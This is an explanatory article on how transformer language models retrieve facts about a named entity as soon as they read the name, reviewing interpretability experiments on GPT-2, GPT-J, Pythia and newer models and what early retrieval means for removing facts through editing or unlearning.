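# Eager attribute retrieval in language models and what it means for unlearning

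## Background: how a language model reads a name

Eager retrieval happens when a language model computes facts about a named person, place, organisation or thing as soon as it reads the name, whether or not the later text needs them. For example, the sentence "Michael Jordan booked a table for four at eight o'clock" has nothing to do with sport, but a researcher who inspects the numbers inside the model at the word "Jordan" can expect to read "basketball" from them. This sentence is only an illustration. In the best-known experiments on athletes, a question about the sport did follow the name. But the model looked up the sport before it reached the question, so it probably does the same when no question follows.

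The timing of retrieval matters to anyone who wants to remove a fact from a model, for instance because the fact is private or dangerous. If the model has already retrieved the fact by the end of the name, a change that acts only afterwards may hide the fact but leave it in place. The central question is whether such a late change can ever count as removal.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The last token of the name, "nea",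 is the first position at which the model has read the whole name.

Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and its value after any given layer is the token's hidden state. A layer does not replace the hidden state but adds two things to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

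Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the attention output, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) output.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. For each token, it assigns weights to the tokens read so far and adds a weighted mixture of information from their hidden states to the token's own. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers often describe MLPs as memory, in which the first matrix detects a pattern (such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan") and the second adds the information associated with it. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

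A language model recalls a fact about a person in two steps, enrichment and extraction. Enrichment, which happens mainly in the early MLP layers, adds attributes such as the person's sport or native language to the hidden state at the last token of the name. In extraction, attention moves the requested attribute to the position where the model produces its answer.

### Why a model would look facts up early

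These models process text from left to right. An attention mask gives every later token a weight of zero, so the model's computation at "Jordan" can't depend on a question that comes after it. The hidden states there are identical whether the text continues with "plays the sport of" or "booked a table".

The model could in principle wait until the end of the question to look up facts about a name. Attention could carry the bare name forward, but fewer layers would then remain for the lookup. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, a public commentary on interpretability research by the AI company Anthropic, argues for the early lookup with the Jordan example. The sport is unlikely to help predict the next word after "Jordan", but any of the facts about him may help with the sentences that follow, so the model retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago" together.

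Training can reward a model for computing something before it is needed, so later usefulness could explain the habit. When the model predicts a later token badly, the correction flows back through attention to the hidden states of earlier tokens. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) use the term "pre-caching" for computing something that doesn't help with the present token because it may help with a later one. They compare this with a second explanation, "breadcrumbs", in which whatever helps with the present token also happens to help with later ones. To test the two explanations, they trained "myopic" models, in which they blocked the backward flow between positions.

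One of their tasks resembles the restaurant sentence. The model receives a stream of random numbers and usually only has to repeat the current one, but with probability *p* it must apply a sine function to each of the previous ten and add up the results. At *p* = 0.01, any single sine has about a 90% chance of never being used. The ordinary model still learned the task, with a normalised error of 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. On real text, small models of the GPT-2 type lost little from myopic training, a result that favours breadcrumbs, though the drop in performance was no longer negligible in the larger Pythia 2.8B.

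Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add another cause, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns where the result is useful will also run where it isn't. A lookup that is useful in "Michael Jordan, the basketball player" would then run in the restaurant sentence too. The paper also reports that myopic training raised the loss considerably, from 2.53 to 3.29, in tiny models trained on children's stories, which is in slight tension with the small effect that Wu and colleagues report. Neither team tested facts about names, so for names this is only a plausible account of how eager retrieval arises.

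The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people, wrote six-sentence biographies of them and trained small models on these from scratch. They then taught each model to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. With one biography per person, always in the same order, the model memorised the text but could answer almost none of the test questions. With several wordings per person, or with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose sharply, and the attributes could be read from the model's internal state at the name. Without that variety, the model had spread them over the other words of the biography, probably because the preceding sentence in a fixed text predicts an attribute as well as the name does. When the text varies, only the name stays constant.

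The architecture permits eager retrieval but does not guarantee it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training a model on varied biographies of some people ("celebrities") also improved its answers about people with only one biography. Eager retrieval may therefore still occur for a private person whom the web describes once, in one wording.

### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

The logit lens takes a hidden state from the middle of the model and turns it into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, using the same conversion the model applies after its last layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and warned that it reveals only part of what the hidden state holds. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails outright on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it works,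 different layers may represent the same thing differently.

Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers a refinement, the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in the hidden state would alter the chance of each token appearing, now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. Including later tokens matters for names because "basketball" is seldom the next word after "Jordan" but is quite likely to appear later.

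A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from hidden states. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses in *Probing Classifiers*. For athletes, the probe learns to predict the sport from the hidden state at the surname. A probe can score well just by memorising which word goes with which label, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on random labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains.

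Patching tests what a hidden state causes by replacing it with one from elsewhere, usually from another run of the model. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, used a variant on prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They took the hidden states at the name after a given layer and copied them into all later layers, so the name received no further processing. For most attributes, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B still answered correctly when the copied states came from the early-to-middle layers.

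Ablation means deleting a component's contribution, often by setting it to zero, and measuring the effect. Geva and colleagues, for example, zeroed the attention or MLP outputs at the last token of the name, ten layers at a time, to find which supply the attributes.

### Decodable and used

A lens or a probe shows that information is decodable, meaning that the right tool can read it from the hidden state. It does not show that the model uses the information to produce its output. A researcher has to intervene, by patching or ablation, to show that. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in their long survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

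The gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses can be wide. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer in 74% of the trials where the model had just given a wrong one. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that category relations were readable in all four models tested, but that the directions carrying them only weakly controlled the predictions of Qwen3 14B.

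Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. Their probe reads from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's hidden state whether a statement is true. They split the hidden state into many simpler components and deleted some of them. Deleting components that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Deleting the same number of components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. On statements that weren't used to select the components, the first two figures were 12% and 8.5%. The effect therefore looks real but smaller than the original figures suggest, and it comes from one model.

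In the restaurant sentence, a probe could decode "basketball", but the model would very likely hardly use it. This is consistent with eager retrieval, which is a claim about what the model computes. It complicates removal, though, because a trace that a probe can still find may have no way to affect the output. There may also be traces that ordinary prompts don't use but that become active again under an unusual prompt or after a little more training.

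### Three separate claims

"The model looks up what it knows when it reads the name" bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others:

- The attributes are available before the model reads the relation, meaning the kind of attribute asked for, such as "plays the sport of".
- The model retrieves them whatever text came before the name.
- The model retrieves every attribute it knows, and not only the prominent ones.

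An experiment can test whether an attribute is available before the model reads the relation only if the name comes first in the prompt. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the causal mask blocks access to later words, so any attribute found at "Jordan" was retrieved without the relation. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation precedes the name, so an attribute found at "Merkel" could be a response to the relation.

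The causal mask does not make the model's representation of a name independent of earlier text, because attention can carry information from that text into the name. An irrelevant opening seems to have little effect. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found that the measured signal at the name was effectively unchanged. An opening that bears on the fact, such as a date, is a harder test of independence.

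The claim about all attributes is the most doubtful. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) applied a simple linear formula to the hidden state at the name in OLMo-3-7B. The formula reproduced the model's own answer for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. It tended to work better for attributes that the model associates with the entity under the neutral prompt "is known for". If less prominent facts form later, by another route, an intervention at the name will miss them.

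### Editing, unlearning and three standards of success

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a trained model, such as the club a footballer plays for, and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. It usually uses a forget set, the data whose content should be removed, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. Either can act upstream, at or before enrichment, or downstream, by blocking extraction or output.

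The most lenient standard for unlearning is that the output no longer shows the fact. A stricter standard is that the hidden states no longer carry it, which a downstream change cannot achieve. If an engineer changes only layer 20 and the layers after it, the hidden states up to layer 19 stay exactly the same for any given text, so a probe that could recover the fact from them still can.

The remaining standard compares the altered model with one that never trained on the forget set. It is stricter than the other two standards in some ways and looser in others. A model that had never seen Pietro Mennea's name might still guess from the spelling that he spoke Italian, so requiring a hidden state with no trace of the right answer is stricter than requiring ignorance. But a model can stop giving the answer, leave nothing that probes can detect, and still fail the comparison. The relearning test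 checks for this by briefly retraining the model on part of the removed material and measuring whether the rest returns, and whether it returns faster than a model that never had it would learn it. The full comparison is often impractical because training a large model again from scratch is very expensive.

If people can use a model only through a chat window, it may be enough to stop it from giving out a phone number. Once the weights can be downloaded, anyone can run the probe or the retraining.

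## How GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia look up facts on reading a name

The idea of eager retrieval comes mainly from 2023 experiments on three open models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion) and Pythia 2.8B. Current models are far stronger. The layer numbers below don't apply to them, and some of the conclusions may not either.

Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J using prompts from CounterFact, a public collection of short factual statements. Each prompt names an entity and a relation and leaves the attribute for the model to fill in. For example, "Beats Music is owned by" should continue with "Apple". They kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. The results therefore describe successful recall and may not hold for facts that a model recalls unreliably.

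### The relation reaches the answer before the name does

A model produces its answer at the last position of the prompt, which is "by" in the Beats Music example. Information from the name can reach that position only through attention. Geva and colleagues blocked this route at chosen layers and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They call the method attention knockout.

It works by changing the scores from which the model computes its attention weights. If $s_{rc}$ is the score that position $r$ gives to position $c$, the weight is

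$$A_{rc} = \frac{e^{s_{rc}}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_{rc'}}}$$

Setting $s_{rc}$ to minus infinity makes the weight zero, and the remaining weights grow to keep the sum at one. Attention knockout extends the causal mask to any pair of positions the researcher chooses, such as "by" and "Music". Information can still pass between the two positions at a neighbouring layer, so Geva and colleagues blocked attention between them in nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

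Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45% and had the largest effect at earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the information from the name does. The name's information arrived at the same layers whether the prompt began with the name or mentioned it later.

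Part of the 60% drop is an artefact, because GPT-type models do worse when they can't attend to the first token of a prompt, whatever it is, and many of these prompts begin with the name. When Geva and colleagues blocked the name but still let the models attend to the first token, the largest drop shrank to 40%, though the order stayed the same.

They also checked which token of the name matters. GPT-2 XL usually still made the same prediction when the last position could attend to the name's final token but no other part of the name. When they blocked attention to that token, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. This is the main reason later studies look for facts at the name's final token.

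### What the hidden state at the name contains

To see what information a name's last token holds, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to its hidden state and took the 50 highest-ranking vocabulary tokens. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list at layer 22 included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The list changes across layers. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2 XL's list included "Jr", "Sr" and "Clarence" at layer 25. At layer 35, it included "NHL" and two of his teams, "Rangers" and "Oilers".

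They turned this impression into a number, the attributes rate. For each entity $s$ they collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it, removed common words and short fragments, and kept the remaining tokens as a candidate set $A_s$, of about 1,100 tokens on average. If $T$ is the set of the 50 top tokens, then

$$\text{attributes rate} = 100 \times \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|}$$

At the last token of the name, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, meaning about 25 of the 50 tokens also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. The rate was much lower at the first token of the name, the token just after the name and the last position of the prompt.

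The attributes rate measures association rather than counting correct facts. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, contained "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A Wikipedia paragraph about Sukarno could easily mention Thailand, and the wrong country would then count as one of his attributes. The layers add a great deal of this association, but some of it is there before any layer has run. The starting vector of a name's best single token scored 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J, while averaging the starting vectors of all the name's tokens gave only 4.1% and 11.5%.

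To find out which part of the layers adds the attributes, Geva and colleagues ablated the MLP or attention outputs at the last name token and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. The rate fell by about 88% without the early MLP outputs and by less than 30% without the attention outputs. GPT-J behaved similarly. This suggests that early MLPs do most of the enrichment.

Later work supports this account for some model families but only partly for others. *The Intrusion Pathway* used a related measure and found that MLP outputs at the name in Llama 3.1 8B favour that entity's attributes over those of other entities. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran similar knockouts on 17 models from four families, using 100 correctly answered facts. The GPT models and most of the Llama models fitted the earlier account,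 but in Llama 3.2 3B and most of the Qwen models, cancelling the early attention outputs also caused a substantial drop.

Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models hold a large share of their facts in early attention layers, which may be too strong. In another test, they corrupted a single influential layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. This reduced the measured contribution to recall by 84% when it was an MLP layer, but by only 8% when it was an attention layer. They attribute the small drop to information travelling around the blocked attention layer. But early attention also has to bring the parts of a name together before the model can look anything up, so cancelling it could ruin recall even if the facts are in the MLPs. Either way, an engineer who wants to remove a fact can't assume that Qwen retrieves it in the same place as GPT-2 XL.

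### How the answer gets out of the name

After enrichment, the model holds many attributes at the name, but only one answers the prompt. Geva and colleagues looked for the layer at which that attribute moves to the last position. They converted each attention output at the last position to vocabulary tokens and counted an extraction event when the top token matched the model's final answer. Attention produced an extraction event in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for the MLP outputs at the same position. When they stopped the last position from attending to the name, the attention rate in GPT-2 XL fell to 30.2%.

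In these cases, attention does more than copy the top-ranked token at the name. The right answer ranked first in the attention output, although its average rank at the name was about 1,000th in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. Extraction also depends on the earlier enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the later attention layers an early, unenriched version of the name's hidden states, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

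It did not fall to zero, though, perhaps partly because attention heads also store some associations. (A head is one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention layer, each with its own weights.) In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose weights directly linked a token of the name to the answer. One head linked "Sven" with "Swedish" and "stadt" with "Germany". Even a perfect deletion of the lookup at the name would leave such links in place. They look more like guesses from spelling than knowledge of a particular person, but they can still produce the right answer.

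About a third of the prompts in GPT-2 XL had no extraction event. A plausible explanation, which Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) offer in *Summing Up The Facts*, is that the answer is often a sum of several contributions, none of which has to be right by itself. They studied 106 prompts on ten relations, mainly in Pythia 2.8B. They calculated how much each attention head directly raised the score of every possible answer, and how much of that increase came from the name's tokens and how much from the relation's.

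Some attention heads, called subject heads, draw almost entirely on the name and extract the same attributes whatever the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads draw on the relation and raise the scores of many countries, or many sports, almost regardless of who the prompt is about. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the last position also promote answers of the right general kind. "United States" should get the highest score because both the name and the relation support it, while "basketball" and "France" each get support from only one.

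The paper illustrates this with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by six. One component adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by three, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of six, although neither component tests for six. Pythia's output shows traces of such a sum. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", Pythia ranked "Italy" first, followed by "Albania", which fits the relation, and "Rome", which fits the name.

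Chughtai and colleagues did not measure how much each mechanism contributes, and they concede that the boundary between the types of head is somewhat arbitrary. Their finding about subject heads is still relevant to eager retrieval because it means that an unrequested attribute can move beyond the name and influence the output. They tested only prompts that called for a fact, so the same heads may be less active in an ordinary sentence about a restaurant.

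A fact is hard to block downstream when the answer comes from a sum of contributions. With the subject heads for sport disabled, the model would probably still name a sport after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", because the relation heads promote sports in general. The mixed heads might still make basketball the top answer.

### When each part of the question takes control

Attention knockout showed that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the name, but it located the layers only roughly. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) measured this by patching in four newer models. Agarwal took prompts for facts such as the capital of France, replaced the hidden state at the last position in a given layer with the one from another prompt, and observed which answer the model gave.

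If the replacement comes from a prompt about the language of France and the model then answers "French", the hidden state at that layer determines the relation. If it comes from a prompt about the capital of Japan and the model answers "Tokyo", the hidden state determines the answer for a specific entity. For each kind of patch, the table gives the first layer where it worked in more than 40% of cases both there and at the next tested layer.

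| Model | Layers in model | Relation takes control at layer | Entity takes control at layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The gap of 10 to 16 layers depends on the 40% cut-off. With a 50% cut-off, it shrinks to 4 layers in Llama 3.2 3B, though the relation came first at every cut-off Agarwal tried.

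Agarwal changed both the requested attribute and the country in one patch, inserting the hidden state from a prompt about the language of Japan into the prompt about the capital of France. With the patch in the middle layers, the model usually answered "French", because the patch carried over the request for a language but not yet the country. With the patch in late layers, the country carried over too, and the model answered "Japanese".

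Agarwal then patched the hidden state at the country's name instead of the last position. In early and middle layers, replacing the hidden state for "France" with the one for "Japan" produced Japan's answer in 90% to 100% of cases, whereas patching the last position almost never did. In late layers the pattern reversed, and patching the name worked only 2% to 4% of the time. Agarwal concludes that the model has the entity's information early and only routes it late.

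The early successes are weaker evidence for eager retrieval than they seem. At the first layers, swapping the hidden state of "France" for that of "Japan" is nearly the same as typing a different word, so it would work even if the model had not yet looked up anything about Japan. The late failures are more informative. After roughly the layer at which the entity begins to determine the answer, editing the hidden state at the name no longer changes that answer. The experiment covers models of up to 8 billion parameters and short fill-in prompts. Only three of its eight prompt types (capitals, languages and chemical symbols) concern facts about the world, and the others ask for such things as plurals and past tenses.

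### A name with no question

These results don't show that a model looks up facts about a name regardless of context, because every prompt asked for a fact. In prompts that began with the name, such as "Beats Music is owned by", no earlier text could have changed the lookup. When the request came first, it may have caused the lookup. The attributes rate averages over both kinds of prompt.

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. They studied one attribute, the sport an athlete plays, in one model, Pythia 2.8B, the smallest they found that could do the task well. The data consisted of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The standard prompt gave the example that Tiger Woods plays golf, then began the same sentence about one of the athletes. They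 chose golf because it doesn't favour any of the three possible answers.

The team first looked for the components that write the sport into the answer. Only a few mattered, and the most important was head 20 in layer 16, or L16H20 for short. It usually attends to the last name token. An attention head applies a fixed matrix to whatever it attends to, and the model's final step compares the result with a vector for each vocabulary token. Multiplying the two gives a ready-made probe:

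$$\text{score}_k = u_k^{\top}\, W\, (x - \bar{x})$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state at the last name token, $\bar{x}$ is its average over athletes, $W$ is the matrix of L16H20, and $u_k$ is the vector for sport $k$ in the final step. The probe predicts the sport with the highest score.

Unlike a trained probe, this one can't memorise labels, because it consists entirely of the model's own weights and the researchers only had to pick the head. It identified the sport correctly for 98% of the athletes. The model itself scored 100%, but only because the researchers had selected athletes whose sport it got right.

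The probe also worked on earlier layers. It was right about 90% of the time at layer 6, and its accuracy had largely levelled off by layer 8, although L16H20 doesn't read the sport until layer 16. Removing the variation in the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards caused only a slight loss, but doing the same in layer 0 or layer 1 had a catastrophic effect. It seems that the first two layers gather the parts of the name at its last token, and that the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then look up the sport.

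To test the effect of context, the team gave the model only a start-of-text marker and the athlete's name, for example "George Brett". The probe's accuracy dropped only a little. This is the best evidence for eager retrieval among the 2023 experiments, because only the name could have prompted the model to retrieve information about sport.

Still, the test has clear limits. It uses a bare name with no context, which is different from a name in an irrelevant context. In a sentence about a restaurant, for example, attention can bring information from other words to the name. The test also covers only one attribute with three possible values, so a random guess is right a third of the time. And these people are famous for their sport, so the result could be quite different for Jordan's place of birth, or for the native language of someone who appears on two web pages.

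The selection of athletes may also make the model look more accurate than it is. The Google DeepMind team points out that if the model had picked a sport at random for a thousand athletes whose sports it hadn't learned, about 333 would have passed a simple test of correctness. To reduce this effect, the team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

In the same data, L16H20 attends to the second-to-last token of the name for some athletes. The team suspects that the model has identified these people before the name is complete, as could happen after four tokens of a five-token name. A change that acts only at the final token of the name would come too late for these athletes.

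### Why the lookup needs a logical AND

The model needs several MLP layers to get from a name to a sport because neither half of a typical name is enough to identify the sport. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but it doesn't follow that someone called Michael Duncan does.

Suppose the model simply added up evidence from the two parts, with a basketball score of $u$ for the first name and $v$ for the surname. Then

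$$\begin{aligned}
&[u(\text{Michael}) + v(\text{Jordan})] + [u(\text{Tim}) + v(\text{Duncan})] \\
&\quad = [u(\text{Michael}) + v(\text{Duncan})] + [u(\text{Tim}) + v(\text{Jordan})]
\end{aligned}$$

If both real players score above the threshold for basketball, their totals add up to more than twice the threshold. The invented people's totals have the same sum, so at least one of them must also count as a basketball player. This is true for any choice of scores, so the model has to respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together. That takes a non-linear operation, which the MLPs provide.

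Adding up the evidence from each token helps somewhat. A probe trained on the plain sum of the two name tokens, before the MLPs had processed it, predicted the right sport about 50% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This is probably because some athletes have a name so distinctive that one token identifies them.

A single neuron (one of the units in an MLP layer) can compute an AND. If two inputs are 1 when the first name is Michael and when the surname is Jordan, and 0 otherwise, then

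$$\max(0,\ \text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1)$$

is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. A separate neuron for every known person would be very wasteful. The Google DeepMind team therefore considered a scheme in which each neuron recognises several people, each person activates several neurons, and the false alarms for names like Tim Jordan cancel out across them. Every such neuron would add all the facts about a person at once.

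If this is right, the same neurons should matter for every fact about the same person. To test this, they took nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model knew, replaced each neuron in MLP layers 2 to 6, one at a time, with its average value over all the athletes, and recorded how the probability of each fact changed. For almost every pair of facts, a neuron's effect on one was at most weakly correlated with its effect on the other. The exception was a moderate correlation between the effects on the year the NBA drafted him (1984) and the year of an Olympic Games (1992), perhaps because both are years.

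Another result counts against the simple scheme. The team measured how far a signal departs from adding up the parts of a name:

$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) - s(\text{Michael + other}) - s(\text{other + Jordan}) + s(\text{other + other})$$

The result is zero if the signal is a plain sum and positive if it behaves like an AND. For a typical athlete, only about 23% of the AND-like part of the sport signal arose in the neurons that pass it directly to L16H20. Most of it arose in earlier neurons that feed into these. The team warns that this analysis involved many subjective choices, but cutting the connections between the MLP layers also hurt performance, which supports the finding.

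They found a rival hypothesis more useful, though they couldn't confirm it. Under this hypothesis, early MLP layers turn each full name into a distinctive code, so that Michael Jordan no longer resembles Michael Smith, and later layers map the codes to attributes. The MLPs do make names that share a part less alike. On a scale where 0 means that the effects of a name's parts still add up and 1 means that invented name combinations look like unrelated names, most MLP outputs scored 0.6 to 0.7. With randomly shuffled weights, they scored 0.2 to 0.4.

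But the two stages aren't cleanly separate. Information about the sport builds up fairly smoothly across the layers, and familiar names produce larger MLP outputs than unfamiliar ones even in the layers that should only be making codes. The clearest single piece of the lookup was a neuron in layer 5 that is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. It also reacts to apparently unrelated text, such as the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links". The team says its attempt to work out fully how these layers perform the lookup mostly failed.

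The results on Jordan suggest that it may be possible to remove his sport upstream without removing his draft year. They also suggest that the model doesn't store "Michael Jordan" in a single place, so removing everything about him would mean finding each fact separately. Both inferences are based on one very famous person and on changes to one neuron at a time. A neuron can look unimportant in such a test because other neurons compensate for its loss, and Hochman and colleagues later found redundancy among the layers that retrieve attributes.

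### How far early layers depend on earlier text

The bare-name result would follow if early layers processed only the last few tokens. The Google DeepMind team tested this idea on arbitrary passages from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They recorded the hidden state at a token in its full passage, then recorded it again with only the most recent five tokens as input. They subtracted the average hidden state from both and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

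The two hidden states were clearly more similar in early layers than in late ones, and their similarity declined gradually over roughly the first ten layers. But it was below 1 even in early layers, and usually stayed below 1 when the team kept ten tokens instead of five. The team calls this a "soft specialisation" in nearby text. As a rough guide, a similarity of 0.9 means that the two vectors share about 81% (0.9 squared) of their content.

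After the first layer, ten tokens of context had noticeably changed the hidden states of punctuation marks and common words such as "the", but had hardly changed those of the letters-only tokens that make up most names and longer words. This gives some support to the claim that the models process names the same way in every context. The team also reports that adding "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" made no substantial difference to the hidden state.

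However, similarity is an imprecise measure here because a hidden state contains much more than the sport. The state could change considerably while "basketball" stayed readable, or change very little and lose that information. The team also used arbitrary passages, rather than choosing ones that conflict with what the model had learned about a name or concern a different period of the person's life.

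## Which attributes a name makes available before any question

The Google DeepMind team showed that Pythia looks up an athlete's sport from the name alone, but athletes are famous for their sport, and the same may not be true of lesser-known attributes. For example, a model might know who Michael Jordan's father is and still not look it up on reading "Jordan". Rohweder and colleagues compared 28 kinds of attribute, building on earlier work that extracts an attribute from a name's hidden state with a simple formula. Their results suggest that a name mainly makes available what the entity is known for.

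### One formula for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether everything a model does between a name and an answer comes close to a single linear formula:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state at the last name token in a middle layer, and $o$ is the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts its answer. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ depend only on the relation, for example "plays the instrument", so they are the same for every name. The formula gives different results for Miles Davis, who played the trumpet, and Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar, because their $s$ differs. Hernandez and colleagues call the formula a linear relational embedding, or LRE.

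They calculated $W$ from eight example facts instead of training it. For each fact, they computed how small changes in $s$ would change $o$. This table of sensitivities is a Jacobian, and $W$ is the average of the eight. The vector $b$ is a constant that makes the formula fit the examples on average. $W$ underestimated how much $o$ changes with $s$, so they multiplied it by a number $\beta$, which they set to 2.25 for GPT-J.

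Faithfulness is the share of names for which the formula and the full model give the same top token, whether or not that token is correct. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the 47 relations. It was much lower when Hernandez and colleagues applied the formula to the name's starting vector, so the formula depends on enrichment.

The formulas came from prompts that made the relation clear, but in an appendix they worked about as well on hidden states from prompts that contained only the name. This is the most important result for eager retrieval because it means that, where an LRE is faithful, the attribute is usually available at the name without any request for it.

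Whether a fact can be read from a name also depends on the layer. In GPT-J, the formula for an athlete's sport worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly, probably because the later layers at the name's position switch to predicting the next word. A probe that reads only a late layer could therefore miss a fact that is easy to read from an earlier one.

For some relations, linear methods fail at every layer. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of those answers.

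A faithful formula may also be less specific than it looks. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the formula for one relation to the facts of another and found that many were interchangeable. For example, the formulas for the colour of a fruit's inside and its outside did about equally well on each other's facts, though neither did well (about 30%). They conclude that the formulas mostly extract coarse properties. By the same logic, a formula for someone's native language might actually be extracting the country associated with that person.

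### Reading the right answer while the model gives a wrong one

Hernandez and colleagues also used LREs in a method they call the attribute lens, which applies the LRE for a chosen relation to a hidden state and converts the result to a ranked list of tokens. They tried it on "Bill Bradley was a", which mentions neither sport nor education. Bradley, a former US senator, had played basketball and studied at Princeton, and the lenses for sport and university both gave high scores to his attributes.

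They then got GPT-J to give wrong answers by putting false statements in the prompt. One kind of prompt gave a false statement twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence a third time. Another gave the statement once and told the model to repeat it exactly. They used 11,891 prompts of each kind, all about facts that GPT-J otherwise gets right.

After the repeated falsehood, the right answer ranked first in the model's output in only 2% of cases, but ranked first in the lens at the last mention of the name in 54%. After the instruction to repeat, the figures were 3% and 63%. The right answer was among the lens's top three in 71% of cases after the falsehood and 78% after the instruction, compared with 41% and 25% for the output.

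This is a small-scale version of the problem with removing a fact downstream. The model no longer answers "London", but "London" is still readable at "England". The experiment is weaker evidence that retrieval is eager, because in the England example "capital city" comes before the name and could have prompted the lookup.

### A lens that doesn't depend on the question

The attribute lens works only for a relation that the researcher has chosen in advance. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, has no such restriction, because it averages the same kind of sensitivities over many prompts and positions instead of one relation's answers:

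$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last-layer hidden state at the same token or a later one. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and converting the result to tokens gives the lens's ranked list.

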